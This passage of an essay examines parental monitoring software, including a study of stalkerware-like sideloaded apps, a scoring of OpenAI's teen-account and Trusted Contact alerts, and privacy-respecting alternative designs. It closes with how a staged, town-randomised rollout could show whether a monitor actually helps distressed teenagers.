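Some apps sold to parents fail nearly all of these tests. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (Maier, Tanczer and Klausner, 2025) compared 20 parental control apps from Google's app store with 20 "sideloaded" ones, which parents download from the seller's own website. The researchers found the sideloaded apps by searching the web with phrases a parent might use, then chose those with the most popular websites. They examined the apps' code and privacy policies in 2024, and used each app for about half an hour while recording the data it sent.

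| | Sideloaded apps | Apps from Google's store |
|---|---|---|
| Disguised their name | 17 of 20 | None |
| Had a privacy policy that covered the app | 10 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Average number of "dangerous" permissions | 21 | 11.8 |
| Average number of trackers | 1.8 | 4.2 |

The disguised apps had names like "WiFi Service", so a child who looked through her phone would think they were part of the system. One app took a picture with the front camera every time somebody unlocked the phone. Seventeen had instructions telling parents to turn off Google's malware scanner, which might otherwise have disabled the app but also protects the child from other harmful software. Three did not use standard encryption, and two of those sent sensitive data that anyone who intercepted it could read.

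These apps don't seem to have been designed only for monitoring children. Twelve of the sideloaded apps were advertised as able to monitor dating services such as Tinder, which are for adults. Five had no features specific to parenting, such as time limits or content filters. Eight matched a list of known stalkerware, software for secretly watching another person, often a partner. Sixteen of the 20 matched another list, but neither list includes an explanation of its criteria, and the second includes ordinary apps that an abuser could misuse.

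Covert monitoring can also affect people other than the child. A father who reads his daughter's messages also reads what her mother writes to her, which could be dangerous if the mother left him because he was violent. Maier and colleagues point out that apps let one parent consent without checking what the other wants. The child usually has no rights in the matter, since only the account holder can request the data or have it deleted. None of the policies gave the child a way to do either, even after turning eighteen.

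The comparison offers some evidence that an outside check works. Google forbids apps in its store to disguise themselves, and none of the 20 did. Seventeen of them also made the monitoring visible, for example with a permanent icon or regular reminders. The rule may not have changed any developer's behavior, though, since a developer who wants to hide an app can sell it elsewhere. The outside check is also limited to what Google chooses to look for. The store's apps contained more trackers than the sideloaded ones, and Life360, which has more than 100 million downloads, matched the first stalkerware list too.

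A reviewer should judge whether an app is covert by what it does on the child's phone, not by where it was downloaded. Bark, the most popular of the sideloaded apps, came from a website but used its own name and icon.

### Two systems at OpenAI

Neither of OpenAI's two alert systems is hidden, so a reviewer has to look more closely. These scores are based on the rules on the company's help pages.

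| Test | Linked teen account | Trusted Contact |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed purpose | Partly | Passes |
| Least information | Passes | Passes |
| End date | Partly | Fails |
| A way to contest a flag | Fails | Partly |
| Exit without penalty | Partly | Passes |
| An independent stop | Fails | Fails |

On a linked teen account, all the alerts concern serious dangers, but OpenAI can add to the list. Linking also gives the parent control over matters unrelated to an emergency, such as whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models. OpenAI turns this setting on by default, and a linked teenager can't change it. The alerts themselves reveal little, since parents can't get a transcript even by contacting customer support.

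The link to a parent's account ends when OpenAI identifies the user as eighteen. The monitoring doesn't ease with age before then, so a girl of seventeen has the same alerts as a girl of thirteen. Either can unlink at any time, but her parent will get a notice.

OpenAI's help page lists whom parents can contact with questions about an alert, but describes no way for the teenager to respond to one. This matters most for alerts about violence. Trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and eating disorders before an alert goes out, but according to the page, the process "may differ" when OpenAI closes an account. A boy who lost his account over a violent short story would have a strong reason to want a chance to respond.

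Trusted Contact covers only suicide, tells the contact very little and lets the user leave freely. It warns the user before reviewers see a conversation, so she can explain herself in the chat. It therefore partly passes the test on contesting a flag, but she has no formal way to correct an alert afterwards. The arrangement also has no end date, so an ex-husband could remain her contact for years because she has forgotten about it. A yearly reminder to confirm or change the contact would fix that.

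Leaving either system stops the alerts, but software still scans the user's conversations. Judged as a whole, OpenAI's monitoring would fail a test of whether users can leave, because they can escape it only by giving up ChatGPT.

Both systems fail the last test. Clinicians advised OpenAI on the design of Trusted Contact, but they can't switch anything off. Common Sense Media can test the alerts and publish what it finds, which puts pressure on the company but gives no one the power to stop it. The scores shouldn't be added up, because good marks for restraint can't make up for having no one who can enforce it.

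### Designs that give back some control

Researchers have built and studied several alternatives to the usual parental control app. *Circle of Trust* (Ghosh, Hughes and Wisniewski, 2020) describes an Android app that lets a teenager earn privacy separately for each contact. The app sorts the people the teenager texts into trusted and untrusted contacts. Parents can read every message to or from an untrusted contact. For trusted contacts, they see only the messages that the software flags as risky and summaries of the conversation, such as how positive it was.

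Everyone starts outside the child's circle of trusted friends. The child can ask to add a friend, and the parent decides. A parent who later wants a friend removed has to ask the child to do it, which gives the child a small but real check on the parent. However, the software's risk detection is crude. It flags swearing, so the parent is shown a trusted friend's message if it contains even one rude word.

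The researchers tested Circle of Trust with 17 pairs of parents and children aged 9 to 17. Each pair tried it and an ordinary app that sends parents every message, in varying order. For each app, they watched a video and used the app on a phone supplied by the researchers. Parents and children found Circle of Trust more useful and less likely to harm trust. Children rated its invasiveness at 2.45 on average, compared with 3.65 for the ordinary app, and parents gave almost the same ratings.

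The pairs did not rate Circle of Trust significantly better at dealing with online risks. Its average ratings were slightly higher, but a study of 17 pairs can reliably detect only large differences. Only eight pairs later installed the app on their own phones, for a two-hour session, so nobody used it day to day.

Some younger children preferred the ordinary app. A ten-year-old girl thought it would help parents explain to children what they had done wrong, and that the other app would suit older children. Some parents of younger children agreed that privacy could wait. A designer could start with close supervision and give children more privacy as they get older, as long as the change doesn't depend entirely on a parent remembering to make it.

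Wang reached similar conclusions from 3,264 reviews of parental control apps. Parents disliked having to approve every video, which one parent said was impossible with a job, but they also disliked banning a whole platform. They preferred flexible categories, such as age ratings, and alerts only for suspicious activity. Children preferred apps that explained why a site was blocked. One child still disagreed with the reasons "all the time" but felt the app at least showed some respect.

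Children also liked apps that let them help set the rules and ask for changes. Wang calls this combination of flexible limits, openness and support for conversation a "zone of best practice", and found that most apps fell outside it. Wang also suggests that parents treat restrictions as scaffolding and remove them as a child learns to handle risks.

Another approach is to let the child watch the parent as well. *Moving Beyond Parental Control toward Community-based Approaches to Adolescent Online Safety* (Akter, Park and Wisniewski, 2025) describes Co-oPS, an app that lets parents and teenagers see which apps the other has installed and what data those apps can use. Each can comment on the other's choices and hide apps they want to keep private.

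In a laboratory study of 19 pairs of parents and teenagers, both groups liked the openness, but some participants feared that hiding apps would damage trust. Parents were comfortable reviewing their teenagers' phones, while the teenagers were reluctant to review their parents'. *Towards Resilience and Autonomy-based Approaches for Adolescents Online Safety* (Park, Akter and colleagues, 2023) reports that the teenagers felt it was not their place and that parents were uneasy about giving up control. Giving both groups the same controls did not give them equal power, since a teenager may hesitate to criticise the phone of a parent who pays for theirs.

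Akter and colleagues also report a month-long trial in which people used Co-oPS in groups they had formed with friends, neighbours or colleagues. Teenagers mostly received help and adults mostly gave it, and those who received it benefited more. This fits Gheaus's proposal that a child should have several adults to turn to. But the trial concerned phone privacy and security, and an adult who is good at spotting suspicious apps may not be able to help with despair.

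Some tools use prompts, which researchers call nudges, to warn the user instead of alerting the parent. When a stranger asks a girl for a photograph, the app might ask her whether she knows this person before she replies. She decides what to do, and nobody else is told. Park and colleagues note that researchers had mostly designed nudges without testing them realistically, and that the few tests relied on what teenagers said afterwards. They asked 14 teenagers to help design the fake users and risky situations for a simulated social network, where the researchers plan to compare nudges in an experiment.

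These studies measure what people prefer or think would help, so they don't show that any of the designs made a child safer. People may like a design because it protects them without humiliating them, or because it is easy to get around. Preference still matters, since people who hate a monitor will soon move their conversations to places it can't read, but a company shouldn't advertise an app as safer just because 17 families liked it.

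### If the people most at risk switch it off

A critic could object that giving people this much control over their monitoring suits only those who are well. Someone planning to kill herself tonight has the strongest reason to switch off the alerts, and she is also the person who needs them most. No design that lets people leave can rule this out. It will sometimes happen, and a person who might have lived may die because of it.

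But people can still evade a monitor they can't turn off. Many of the children in the Circle of Trust study said they would use another messaging service if their parents installed the ordinary app. A teenager who can't turn off ChatGPT's alerts can likewise talk to another chatbot, or stop mentioning suicide. If 30 of 100 teenagers in danger would use an off switch, removing it produces more alerts only if fewer than 30 would evade the monitor instead. Even if the numbers were equal, the switch would do less harm, because a girl who turns off the alerts can still tell the chatbot how she feels and get the number of a crisis line from it, which she can't do if she goes silent or leaves.

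Compulsory monitoring may also miss the people it is meant to protect. Park and colleagues describe a study in which 173 people aged 13 to 21 shared their private Instagram messages. The group with the most self-harm offline did not discuss self-harm in the conversations they marked as unsafe, which were more often sexual. Software that looked for talk of self-harm in those messages would have missed most of this group, even if they could not switch it off. They may have talked about self-harm elsewhere, though, and people might tell a chatbot things they would never tell a friend.

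Others have nobody to receive the alert. Park and colleagues note that foster children face greater risks online and often have no parent who is closely involved. A linked account doesn't help a child who has no parent to link to. That child would benefit more from choosing who receives the alert, or from a counsellor the company pays for.

The objection is strongest for young children, who can't yet judge the risk, and for adults who know that they turn against help when they are ill. Those adults can choose a delayed off switch in advance. Gheaus argues that children shouldn't be free to leave every adult who cares for them, but should be able to get away from a particular one. Applied to monitoring, this would let a teenager change who receives her alerts, without her parent's permission, before she turns them off altogether. Some teenagers who would otherwise turn the monitor off may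 only want to keep one person from finding out.

### Finding out whether a monitor helps

A company can't settle these arguments by counting alerts. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new monitor covers 1,000 teenagers in serious distress. It sends alerts about 200 of them, and 120 get help from a parent as a result. But another 150, who would have practised by telling the chatbot and then got help from an adult, now tell nobody. The company can report 200 alerts and 120 teenagers helped, even though 30 fewer got help than before.

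A better evaluation starts with a staged rollout, in which the company launches the monitor first in a randomly chosen half of a set of towns. Choosing whole towns is better than choosing individual teenagers, because a girl without the alerts might still become more guarded after hearing about a classmate's.

This requires more people because teenagers in the same town tend to resemble one another. If researchers survey *m* teenagers in each town, and *ρ* is the correlation between two from the same town, they need 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ* times as many people as if they chose individuals. With 20 teenagers per town and a correlation of 0.02, the multiplier is 1.38. A trial that needed 400 teenagers in each group would need about 550 in each, from 28 towns.

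The waiting towns show what would have happened anyway. This table gives the share of distressed teenagers who told an adult how they felt.

| Invented figures | Before the launch | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towns with the monitor | 41% | 44% | +3 points |
| Towns still waiting | 40% | 46% | +6 points |

Disclosure rose by three points in the launch towns and by six elsewhere, perhaps because of a popular television series about depression. The monitor may therefore have kept disclosure three points lower than it would have been, though a company that looked only at its launch towns would conclude that it had encouraged teenagers to talk. A difference that small could easily be chance unless the survey reached thousands of distressed teenagers.

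The researchers should publish their main outcome measure before the launch. If they track ten independent measures that the monitor doesn't affect, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the usual 5% level. A company could then advertise whichever one came out well. A good main measure would be the share of teenagers in serious distress who got help from another person within a week. It counts both those who got help because of an alert and those who asked for it themselves, and it falls if the monitor stops teenagers from speaking up.

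Other measures would help explain the result:

- *Disclosure:* whether distressed teenagers told the chatbot, a friend or an adult, and what they decided not to say.
- *Trust:* whether teenagers trust their parents and the chatbot, according to the teenagers themselves.
- *Alerts:* how many went out, how many were false and what the recipients did.
- *Serious harm:* how many young people in each town needed hospital treatment for self-harm.

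The researchers should also say in advance that they will look separately at teenagers who get on badly with their parents. An average could hide harm to these teenagers, and a company that found the harm only afterwards might dismiss it as chance. People who don't work for the company should question the teenagers.

An outside board should see the results as they come in and have the power to halt the trial from the first day, for example if the share of distressed teenagers who tell anyone falls by more than five percentage points. The company should also commit beforehand that, if the results are bad, it will switch the monitor off in the towns that have it and not introduce it in the towns still waiting. By the time the results are in, the company will have a finished product and a reason to keep it.
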